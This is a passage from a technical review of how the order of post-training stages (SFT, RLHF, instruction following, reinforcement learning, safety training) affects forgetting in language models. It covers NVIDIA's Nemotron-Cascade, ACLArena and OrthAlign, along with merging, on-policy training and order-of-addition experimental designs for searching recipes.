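In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one domain at a time. They put RLHF first because it made responses less wordy and repetitive, which helped the model reason within a limited response length. The later stages move from general to specialized skills so that general training doesn't overwrite the specialized ones. Separate stages also save time, because math training doesn't have to wait for code to be run and tested, which takes much longer than checking a mathematical answer.

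The table gives scores for the 14B reasoning model. The last column follows the mathematics, code and software-engineering stages.

| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction following | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (human preference) | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
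| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

These results mostly support the researchers' claim that later reinforcement learning rarely harms earlier gains. About 78% of the ArenaHard gain from RLHF lasted to the end, as did all of the instruction-following gain. The main exception is RLHF, which lowered the IFEval score by 13.6 points, and by about 21 points on the two 8B models.

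The researchers offer four explanations for the low forgetting:

- Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing in the data.
- It rewards good outcomes and does not require exact wording.
- The rewards for different domains mostly agree, since accurate and concise answers help in all of them.
- The prompts in different stages overlap very little.

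These explanations are plausible, but the stage-by-stage scores aren't enough to distinguish between them. The training had no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that is not the explanation. For the reasoning-only models, part of the explanation may be that the instruction-following stage kept RLHF's objective. A response that broke an instruction scored 0, and one that followed it scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 from the RLHF reward model. Without the bonus, a badly written summary could get the maximum score for staying under 300 words.

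Wang, Lee and colleagues also tried other arrangements. Putting instruction following before RLHF gave "much worse results" on the 8B model that can answer with or without reasoning. In an early study, they ran mathematics and code before RLHF and instruction following. They changed this order because mathematics training started from a higher level after RLHF and needed fewer steps. Starting mathematics straight after RLHF, without instruction following in between, gave very similar results. They give no scores for these comparisons.

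### The same two stages, reversed

The next NVIDIA model put instruction-following training before RLHF. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that instruction-following training can lower human-preference scores, while their RLHF has a negligible effect on instruction following. The more damaging stage therefore goes first, and the later one repairs the damage. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, the model scored 83.1% after the first stage and 82.9% at the end.

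The reward model may explain the change. The first project's reward model gave a single score, and its researchers suggested that a large generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, might follow strict instructions better. The second project used a generative one. However, the pretrained model, the SFT data and the training tasks also changed, so the reason is uncertain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model's behaviour.

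They still saw skills rise and fall between stages, so they added a distillation stage to recover the losses. In this stage, the model writes a response, and training raises the probability of each token to which a teacher for the response's domain assigns a higher probability than the model does. Each teacher is an earlier checkpoint, or a branch from one, chosen for its strength in that domain.

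The teacher chosen for mathematics was the original SFT checkpoint, which suggests that the first two reinforcement-learning stages had not improved the model's performance in mathematics. In a separate comparison, distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

### Do DeepSeek and NVIDIA disagree about forgetting?

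DeepSeek merged its reinforcement-learning tasks into one stage to avoid forgetting, whereas NVIDIA trained its own in successive stages and reported little forgetting. These reports are compatible. A merged stage keeps every objective in training, but a model trained in successive stages may also forget little if the rewards are consistent or if a later reward includes an earlier one. Neither developer has published a comparison of the two arrangements on the same model and data, so it is unknown which gives the better final model.

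The recipes are also more similar than they appear. DeepSeek-V3.2 trains its domains separately before merging them. Nemotron-Cascade 2 trains science questions, tool use and structured output together, because Yang and colleagues saw no loss from mixing them and the responses took similar amounts of time to generate and check.

One practical argument for separate stages is that each can have its own settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* itself reports that domains need different strengths of penalty for diverging from the reference model, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. However, a merged stage could handle this by varying the penalty by task.

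### A controlled sequence in *ACLArena*

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a sequentially trained model with specialists trained from the same starting point, Qwen3-8B-Base. The sequential model was trained on mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction following, in that order. The researchers ordered the stages by prerequisites, with reasoning first, then a task with one tool, then a task with up to fifteen tools. They deliberately kept this order fixed.

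The researchers used reinforcement learning alone for mathematics and instruction following. For search and e-commerce, they started with SFT on successful attempts to teach the model how to call tools. When they tried reinforcement learning on search without this step, format errors and cut-off responses increased. These measurements support the first step in Verma's order.

The table shows one test for each task. Each specialist trained only on the task in its column.

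| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (NQ) | E-commerce (τ³-Retail) | Instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Specialist in each task | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

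The final model was about 16 points below the specialists on mathematics and search, but only 1 to 4 points below them on the last two tasks. Most of the loss came from the e-commerce stage, which erased the earlier gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in search.

If earlier stages prepare the model for later ones, as the argument from prerequisites holds, the model should score higher after each stage than a specialist trained on that stage alone. The search score was 45.2 when search was trained after mathematics, but 49.9 when it was trained directly from the pretrained model. The e-commerce score was 34.0 in the sequence and 33.2 alone, a difference within the reported variation. However, the earlier stages helped on a held-out customer-service domain, where the model trained in sequence scored 74.2 and the specialist scored 65.8.

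The effect of a stage also depended on what came before it, so the results could not have been predicted by adding up the effects of separate stages. Instruction-following training lowered the mathematics score from 6.5 to 0 when applied to the pretrained model, but raised it from 6.0 to 10.2 when applied at the end of the sequence.

#### Why so much more forgetting than in Nemotron-Cascade?

SFT is a likely reason for the difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that SFT typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. They also took responses the model wrote after its mathematics stage and tested whether later checkpoints would still choose the same next token at each position. The results were consistent with the weight measurements.

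The token was nearly certain at over 90% of positions, and the checkpoints agreed on more than 99% of these. The changes were concentrated at the uncertain positions. On responses to a graduate-level science test, agreement at these uncertain positions was 73.7% after the search stage, fell to 69.4% after e-commerce SFT, and stayed there after e-commerce reinforcement learning. SFT therefore caused almost all of the change during the e-commerce stage. Token agreement does not measure accuracy, so a direct test would compare the mathematics and search scores before and after each half of that stage.

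This result fits NVIDIA's observation that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Nemotron-Cascade does all its SFT before the sequence of domains, whereas *ACLArena* returns to SFT in the middle of the sequence.

#### What the weights show

The researchers also compared the directions in which training moved the weights. In a two-dimensional projection, the four specialists moved in distinct directions. Each stage of the sequence moved the model towards the matching specialist, but the model never fully aligned with it. The researchers attribute this gap to interference that accumulates across stages.

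A second measurement was the cosine between checkpoints' total movements from the pretrained model. It was about 0.08 between the mathematics checkpoint and each of the last two checkpoints, and 0.98 between the last two. Wang, Wang and colleagues interpret the low value as evidence that later stages almost entirely rotated away the mathematics direction. But the cosine can also be low because later updates are much larger. If a movement of length 1 is fully preserved and a perpendicular movement of length 12 follows it, the cosine between the first movement and the total is also about 0.08.

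The researchers acknowledge that the high value has a similar explanation, because each total includes all the movements before it. The updates from reinforcement learning alone were almost perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value, but this does not rule out an order effect.

#### Recovering the lost skills

*ACLArena* compares three ways to repair the sequential model. The first is distillation, with the checkpoint from each stage as the teacher for that stage's task. The second is SFT on successful responses from the specialists, and the third is averaging the weights of the four checkpoints.

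The proposed method, Mixture of Low-Rank Experts, begins with the SFT repair. It then freezes the model and uses reinforcement learning to train a separate LoRA adapter for each task. At inference, the system selects an adapter based on the tools and instructions in the current environment. No adapter can overwrite another, so their training order should not matter.

| Model | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions | Average |
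|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 39.5 |
| With distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 | 44.7 |
| With SFT on specialists' responses | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With averaged weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 | 35.0 |
| Mixture of Low-Rank Experts | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 | 47.2 |
| Specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 | 48.8 |

On the simple average of the four tests, the proposed method closes about 82% of the gap between sequential training and the specialists, and distillation closes about 56%. The proposed method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses different weights for each task, while the other methods use one set for all tasks. It also requires training the specialists first. Wang, Wang and colleagues have not tested it on conversations that change task midway or need two skills at once.

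### Where safety training goes

The *ACLArena* pipeline includes a final safety stage before deployment, but the experiments end with instruction following and don't test safety. They therefore can't show whether safety training would damage the four skills or whether putting it last would make the model safer.

Other developers place safety training at different points. DeepSeek-R1 includes it in the last stage of reinforcement learning. According to *ACLArena*, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also ends with a light stage of reinforcement learning on safety, excessive refusals and style, which includes some science and coding data to preserve reasoning. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has about 4,000 safety examples among the more than 20 million in its SFT data, and seven more stages follow SFT. The main results for both Nemotron-Cascade models include no safety benchmark, so they don't show how much of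 the safety training lasted.

### What a successful pipeline can show

A strong released model shows that its training order was adequate for that model, data and set of rewards, but not that the order was the best. Five reinforcement learning domains alone can be ordered in 120 ways, and Wang, Lee and colleagues mention only a few alternatives to theirs.

Settings other than the learning rate can also favour the usual order. In Nemotron-Cascade, instruction-following training made the model's responses less varied, so the mathematics and code stages used more random sampling to restore the variety.

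Comparing finished models from different developers doesn't solve this problem. Nemotron-Cascade 2 outperforms NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano on nearly all reported benchmarks, although both start from the same pretrained model. But their post-training data and methods also differ, so order may account for much of the gap or none of it. Developers who copy a published order should at least retest the pairs of stages that conflict, because NVIDIA reversed the order of RLHF and instruction following only three months after the first report.

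## Can training be made less sensitive to order?

NVIDIA had to find a new order for two stages when its models and rewards changed. A training method that gave much the same model in either order would avoid that work. But low order sensitivity isn't enough to make a method good, because a learning rate of zero gives the same model in every order and the model learns nothing. A remedy therefore has to produce similar models in either order that also do well on both tasks.

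### Replay and joint training

Replay mixes some of an earlier stage's data into a later stage. Its effect is easy to calculate for the one-weight example from the second section, where loss A is lowest at 1 and loss B is lowest at −1, with twice the curvature. Suppose that both stages run until they converge, and that a share ρ of the second stage's loss comes from the first stage's objective. Setting the gradient of the mixed loss to zero gives the final weights

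$$\theta_{AB} = \frac{3\rho - 2}{2 - \rho}, \qquad \theta_{BA} = \frac{1 - 3\rho}{1 + \rho}.$$

| Replay share ρ | A then B | B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | −0.89 | 0.64 | 1.53 |
| 25% | −0.71 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

At 50%, the second stage trains jointly on both losses, and the first stage no longer affects the result. In a real network with many minima, however, the starting point could still have some effect.

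The conflict between the tasks also remains. At −0.33, the losses are 0.89 on A and 0.44 on B, although either loss could reach zero on its own. A shuffled mixture is also not always the best use of the data. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, one sequence beat the shuffled run.

A small amount of replay may be enough if the later stage suppresses a skill without erasing it. A result in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* suggests this, because safety recovered when the model was retrained on 5% of the safety data. However, that retraining happened after the later stage, and the data wasn't mixed into the stage itself. The joint methods of Fernando and colleagues and DeepSeek's merged reinforcement-learning stage go beyond replay by training on all the objectives together.

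Replay needs the earlier data, which a customer who fine-tunes a released model often doesn't have. *Selective Generalization*, a post about learning a new task without losing alignment, lists seven methods, including mixing in alignment data and giving that data extra weight. Another penalizes divergence from the starting model on alignment data. This addresses the weakness Fernando and colleagues saw in the usual penalty, which covers only the current stage's data. The method still needs prompts like the earlier ones, but not necessarily the original responses.

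Joint training is also awkward when the objectives need different methods. SFT and reinforcement learning run at different speeds, and their losses have different scales. A weak model may also need SFT before reinforcement learning, and mixing the two doesn't remove that dependency.

The developer must also choose how much weight each objective gets. *MGDA-Decoupled* argues that fixed weights can systematically neglect objectives that are harder to optimize, and proposes looking for a direction that improves all objectives at once. Such a direction doesn't always exist. In the one-weight example, no direction improves both tasks when the model's weight is between −1 and 1, so the developer still has to decide which task matters more.

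### Restricting later updates

*OrthAlign* keeps the stages in sequence but limits the directions in which later stages can change the weights. For the first objective, it trains a LoRA adapter with ordinary DPO, adding a matrix ΔW to each layer the adapter covers. The method then has three steps.

1. Singular value decomposition splits the effect of ΔW on a layer's input x into separate parts,

$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)\,u_i,$$

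where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each part. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero strengths. The first objective therefore changes the layer's output in at most 16 directions and leaves the others free.

2. The algorithm decides how many free directions the second objective may use. It raises the strengths of k free directions to the average of the first 16, as a stand-in for a second update, and measures how far a reward on the first objective's data falls. A binary search finds the largest k that keeps the fall within a set tolerance.

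3. The chosen directions form the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ projects onto them. Multiplying the second objective's gradients by P confines its changes to those output directions.

By default, the search keeps at least about two-thirds of the original reward. In one set of measurements, the average reward was 3.72 with no extra directions, 2.50 with 12 and 2.45 with 13, so the limit would be 12 directions.

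The curvature estimate in the second section suggests that A's loss should rise very little if stage B moves the weights only in directions where that loss is nearly flat. *OrthAlign* proves a bound of this form, but the proof has two weaknesses. It limits the increase in a safety score for which higher is better, so the bound must be restated for a loss before it limits any damage. It also takes the protected directions from the curvature of the safety objective, while the algorithm takes them from the adapter, and these may differ. Later layers can also recombine outputs that were separate in an earlier layer. The reward check in step 2 is therefore an important safeguard.

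#### The order test

The researchers trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. The harmlessness score is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier classified as safe, and the helpfulness score is a win rate on general questions.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
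| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07 | 71.12 | 79.59 |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69 | 61.87 | 77.27 |

The paper describes the method as strongly robust to training order because the average of harmlessness and helpfulness differs by only 2.3 points between orders. But reversing the order raised harmlessness by 4.6 points and lowered helpfulness by 9.3, so each objective still did better when trained last. When trained first, harmlessness kept about 95% of its single-objective gain, but helpfulness kept only about 44%.

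A comparison with ordinary DPO is difficult because the paper's DPO rows contain an error. They list the same scores for both training orders, 75.07 for harmlessness and 62.36 for helpfulness, but different averages, 64.41 and 68.72. Only the second average fits those scores. Another table gives DPO with harmlessness first a score of 66.53 for harmlessness and 72.29 for helpfulness. If the repeated scores belong to the reverse order, changing the order changed DPO's harmlessness score by 8.5 points and its helpfulness score by 9.9, but the average by only 0.7.

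On that reading, OrthAlign roughly halved the order effect on harmlessness and barely changed it on helpfulness. It more clearly improved the model's overall performance, with averages 8 to 10 points above DPO's in both orders.

After training for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in that order, OrthAlign scored 87.3 on harmlessness, 71.6 on helpfulness and 66.6 on truthfulness, compared with 52.7, 70.9 and 67.0 for ordinary DPO. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmlessness, the objective trained first.

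The method requires decomposing each adapted layer, measuring reward repeatedly and having some data from the earlier objective, so a developer without that data can't use it. Each new objective also leaves fewer safe directions for the next. In a test with two objectives, harmlessness was 93.8% when the second objective could use 12 directions and 81.3% when it could use 26.

### Training separately and adding the changes

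Task arithmetic, a form of model merging, avoids a sequence altogether. The developer trains a separate copy of the same starting model $\theta_0$ for each objective, then adds the changes in the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + (\theta_A - \theta_0) + (\theta_B - \theta_0).$$

Addition gives the same sum in any order, so the order effect is exactly zero for any number of objectives.

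The one-weight example shows that this guarantees little. If the weight starts at 0, training on A changes it by +1 and training on B changes it by −1. These changes sum to 0, so the model ends up back where it started, with losses of 0.5 and 1. With more weights, the changes rarely cancel completely, but they can still interfere. If the copy trained on A has converged, adding B's change $\Delta\theta_B$ raises A's loss by about $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_B^{\top}H_A\,\Delta\theta_B$, the same expression as for forgetting in sequential training.

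Merging also prevents B's training from building on A or correcting A's side effects, because each copy trains alone. For example, if reinforcement learning needs a model that has already been through SFT, the developer can't run both stages separately from the pretrained model and add the results.

*OrthAlign* compares sequential DPO with three merging methods. Soups averages the weights of the separately trained models. KnOTS transforms their LoRA updates into a shared set of directions before merging them. TSV-M drops the less important parts of each update and reduces the overlap between the rest. The table gives the average of the harmlessness and helpfulness scores for two models and two sources of helpfulness data.

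| Method | Llama 3, UltraFeedback | Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 69.4 | 65.2 | 62.6 | 57.1 |
| Soups | 59.8 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| TSV-M | 67.4 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| KnOTS | 72.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.7 |
| OrthAlign | 79.0 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Order can't affect simple averaging, but it still did worse than sequential training in three of the four cases. KnOTS did better in all four and TSV-M in three, which suggests that handling the overlap between updates matters more than avoiding sequential training. But these results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they include DPO in only one order.

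Averaging again obscures a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. With Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, KnOTS scored 85.5 on harmlessness and 59.7 on helpfulness, while sequential DPO scored 66.5 and 72.3. A developer who cares more about helpfulness would choose the sequential model.

Averaging checkpoints also did worse than sequential training in *ACLArena*, but the checkpoints came from a single sequence, so the average still depended on the order. Separate models can be trained at the same time, but the developer has to choose how strongly to scale each model's change.

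### Training on the model's own outputs

If later stages did little damage, their position would matter less. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, training each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The gain is the rise in accuracy on that task, and the drop is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

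| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

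GRPO caused much less forgetting than SFT in all six cases, although SFT gained more on IFEval. Some of the SFT drop may come from a change in answer format. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. It seems more likely that the model had started answering everything in the style of a puzzle than that it had lost all its knowledge.

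To find the cause, Chen and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each response with its group's average, learned less but also forgot little. They conclude that the main cause is on-policy data, the responses the current model generates during training.

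SFT can get much of this benefit by training on new responses that the model generates at the start of each pass through the data. In experiments, this matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. It takes less computation than generating responses at every step, but it still requires a way to identify correct responses and a model that sometimes produces them.

On-policy training may still cause forgetting when a stage teaches something very unlike the model's current behaviour. In a simulation that represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a probability distribution, reinforcement learning preserved the old peak when the new one was nearby but began to damage it when the new one was far away.

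#### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or SFT with dozens of settings for each, and measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities than SFT.

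One hypothesis is that forgetting depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting and final models, measured on the new task's prompts. In a small image-classification network, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

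Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that on-policy training reweights responses the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a correct short answer 30% of the time, a correct long answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 75% short and 25% long, with a divergence of 0.92 (log(1/0.4)) from the original model. SFT on the long answers alone would also make every answer correct, but with a divergence of 2.30 (log(1/0.1)). They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original model.

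In the image task, the closest correct labels could be calculated directly, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The result of training therefore mattered more than the method. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. On the 1.5B Qwen model trained on MMLU, SFT on the starting model's own correct responses gave a smaller divergence than SFT on a larger model's responses (3.0 versus 9.2) but a larger drop (14.0 points versus 11.9).

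SFT can move a model far from its starting point even when it trains on those self-generated responses, although in theory the starting model's own correct answers should be the closest possible target. When the 1B Llama model trained on such answers for MMLU, it ended at a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while with GRPO it ended at 4.1 and lost 0.3. SFT evidently carried the model well past the nearby target, perhaps because it had only a few responses per prompt and a high learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but also kept the model from reaching the same gain.

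The advantage of reinforcement learning may also be harder to see outside controlled experiments. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference across released reasoning models, though the models also differed in their data.

Neither *Retaining by Doing* nor *RL's Razor* compared two stages in both orders, so their results show that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but not that it reduces the order effect. By the identity in the first section, the order effect on task A is the forgetting of A plus the change in A's result from training on B first. On-policy data reduces the first term but may not reduce the second. In Nemotron-Cascade, for example, the head start that RLHF gave to mathematics training would remain even if no stage caused any forgetting.

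## How many recipes does ordering add, and how can they be searched?

The remedies in the previous section reduce forgetting, but none removes the need to choose an order. The number of possible recipes also grows very quickly with the number of interventions. Take a developer who is considering five for a pretrained model:

- SFT on instructions;
- DPO for helpfulness;
- reinforcement learning on mathematics;
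- safety training;
- unlearning of hazardous knowledge.

### Counting the recipes

If order didn't matter, the developer would only decide whether to include each intervention, which gives 2⁵ = 32 recipes. When order matters, there are n!/(n−k)! ways to choose k of n interventions and arrange them, so the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}.$$

For n = 5 interventions, each used at most once, there are 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326 ordered recipes, where the first 1 is the pretrained model with no further training. If each intervention also has two possible settings, such as a high and a low learning rate, the term for recipes with k interventions is multiplied by $2^k$.

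| Interventions | Subsets | Ordered subsets | Ordered subsets, two settings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 79 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 | 6,331 |
| 8 | 256 | 109,601 | 17,017,969 |

Going from five interventions to eight multiplies the number of subsets by 8 and the number of ordered subsets by about 336. These counts assume that a recipe uses each intervention at most once. They would be higher if recipes could return to an earlier method, as *ACLArena* does with SFT.

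### Precedence rules

Some orders are not worth testing because a stage depends on an earlier one. If the developer uses all five interventions, there are 120 orders, but only 4! = 24 of them start with SFT. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments*, show that when groups of stages must follow each other in a fixed sequence, the number of allowed orders is the product of the factorials of the group sizes, here 1! × 4!. Also fixing the order of one pair within a group, such as DPO before reinforcement learning, halves the number to 12.

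The rule also reduces the number of recipes with optional stages. If SFT is always included and always first, 65 of the 326 remain.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* uses this rule for SFT, DPO and GRPO. SFT always comes first because it teaches the model to answer with an option number, which the later stages and the evaluation require. Only five of the 16 ordered subsets of these interventions satisfy the rule, and the researchers tested all five.

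Other rules rest on a developer's judgment about what works best. Verma's book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), puts DPO before reinforcement learning because heavy training on task rewards may otherwise make a model less polite or weaken a safety guardrail in exchange for a slightly higher completion rate. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, orders its reinforcement-learning stages by how easily a model can exploit their rewards, with reasoning and code early and training on human preferences last.

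These two rules place preference training on opposite sides of task training. Both could be right, since DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. But a developer who treated either rule as fixed would never test the other order. It is safer to exclude an order only when a stage cannot work in that position, and to treat other rules as guesses about which order to try first.

### Sharing checkpoints

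Running all 120 five-stage orders separately would take 600 stage runs. Many of these would be repeats, since every order that starts with SFT and then DPO can share the checkpoint after those two stages. Sharing checkpoints turns the orders into a tree with 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 stage runs. Each intermediate checkpoint is also the result of a shorter recipe, so the tree covers all 326 ordered subsets of the five stages, including the starting model.

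If each stage run takes 20 GPU-hours (20 hours on one graphics processor), the tree takes 6,500 GPU-hours, or about 270 GPU-days, for one random seed. Fixing SFT first reduces the tree to 65 stage runs, or about 54 GPU-days. A tree for eight interventions with no precedence rules would take about 250 GPU-years.

The figure of 20 GPU-hours is illustrative, and real stages differ greatly in the compute they need. *Rufus-Air* advises developers to budget for each reinforcement-learning stage separately instead of using an average. The total compute for the search also depends on where a compute-heavy stage falls in the order. If reinforcement learning must come last of the five stages, the developer has to run it 24 times, once for each order of the other four, but only once if it must come first.

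When recipes share checkpoints, an unusually good or bad SFT run affects every recipe that builds on it, so the 120 final scores are not independent. To measure this variation, the developer has to repeat the early stages with new seeds as well as the late ones.

### Describing an order by its pairs

Statisticians study the same problem in order-of-addition experiments, which Stokes and Xu describe as popular in fields such as medicine, biochemistry and food science. Voelkel's *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher's experiment with a woman who claimed she could taste whether tea or milk had gone into her cup first.

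In 1995, Van Nostrand proposed describing an order by the relative positions of each pair of components. For interventions i and j, let $z_{ij}$ be +1 if i comes before j and −1 if j comes before i. The pairwise-order model for the expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \beta_0 + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,z_{ij}.$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the average score over all orders. Each $\beta_{ij}$ is half the order effect of one pair, because swapping neighbouring stages i and j changes $z_{ij}$ from +1 to −1 and leaves every other pair unchanged. The model has n(n−1)/2 order terms plus the intercept, so it describes the 120 orders of five interventions with 11 numbers.

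If SFT always comes first, the order within each of the four pairs that include it never changes, so the effects of those pairs cannot be separated from the intercept. Chen and colleagues drop such terms, which leaves six order terms and the intercept.

#### Choosing which orders to run

*Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (Peng, Mukerjee and Lin, 2018) proves that running every order once gives the best estimates for that number of runs, by several standard criteria. A much smaller set of orders can give the same information per run if, for any two pairs of interventions, each combination of their relative orders makes up the same share of runs as in the full set. Voelkel calls such a set an order-of-addition orthogonal array and shows that, with more than three interventions, the number of runs must be a multiple of 12.

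One of his designs fits the example with SFT first. Let D stand for DPO, R for reinforcement learning, S for safety training and U for unlearning. The twelve orders after SFT are:

- DRUS, DSRU, DURS;
- RDSU, RSUD, RUSD;
- SDUR, SRDU, SUDR;
- UDSR, URDS, USRD.

Each intervention appears three times in each position, and within every pair, each intervention comes before the other in six orders. If the model is correct, the predicted score for any of the 24 orders has 7/12 the variance of a single run's score, because each prediction uses all the runs.

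The developer may also want to include a conventional order that isn't in the list, such as DRSU. Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou (2026), in *Exact optimality of augmented order-of-addition designs*, prove that adding any order to an orthogonal array gives the best possible design of the new size, by a standard measure of how much information a design gives about all the terms together. The developer can therefore choose any order for the thirteenth run.

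With shared checkpoints, the twelve orders take 41 stage runs, compared with 65 for the whole tree. Running only half the orders saves just 37% of the training, and the whole tree also provides the shorter recipes. For a search this small, the developer might as well run the whole tree.

The advantage is much larger with eight interventions. If SFT comes first, the other seven have 5,040 orders, and the tree takes 13,700 stage runs, or about 31 GPU-years. Voelkel found a set of 24 orders for seven components with a D-efficiency of 0.99, so it provides nearly as much information per run as the full set. Training those 24 orders would take at most 169 stage runs, or about 141 GPU-days.

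These designs can also vary settings as well as order. Voelkel added four factors with two levels each to a 24-order design for five components. A developer with five training stages could use those factors for the learning rates of four of them and run 24 of the 1,920 possible combinations of order and learning rates. The developer could then estimate the average effect of each learning rate, but the runs would not show whether the best rate for a stage depends on that stage's position.

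#### Optional interventions

The model needs more terms if the developer can leave interventions out. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a recipe includes intervention i and 0 otherwise, and set $z_{ij}$ to 0 unless both members of the pair are present. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \beta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\gamma_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,z_{ij},$$

where

- $\beta_0$ is now the score of the starting model;
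- $\alpha_i$ is the effect of using intervention i alone;
- $\gamma_{ij}$ is how much the effect of using both interventions differs from the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the two orders;
- $\beta_{ij}$ is half the order effect, as before.

For five interventions, this gives an intercept, 5 main effects, 10 interactions and 10 order terms, or 26 parameters for 326 recipes. The general count is 1 + n² parameters, so eight interventions need only 65 parameters for 109,601 recipes. *Optimal designs for order-of-addition screening factorial experiments* (Chai, Hu and Wang, 2025) studies designs for a closely related problem, in which there are more components than available positions.

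The simplest set of recipes that can estimate all 26 parameters contains the starting model, the five single stages and the 20 ordered pairs. Training them takes only 25 stage runs, or 500 GPU-hours in the example. If the order effects of these pairs vary as widely as those Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured, most of the effort should go to the few pairs with large effects.

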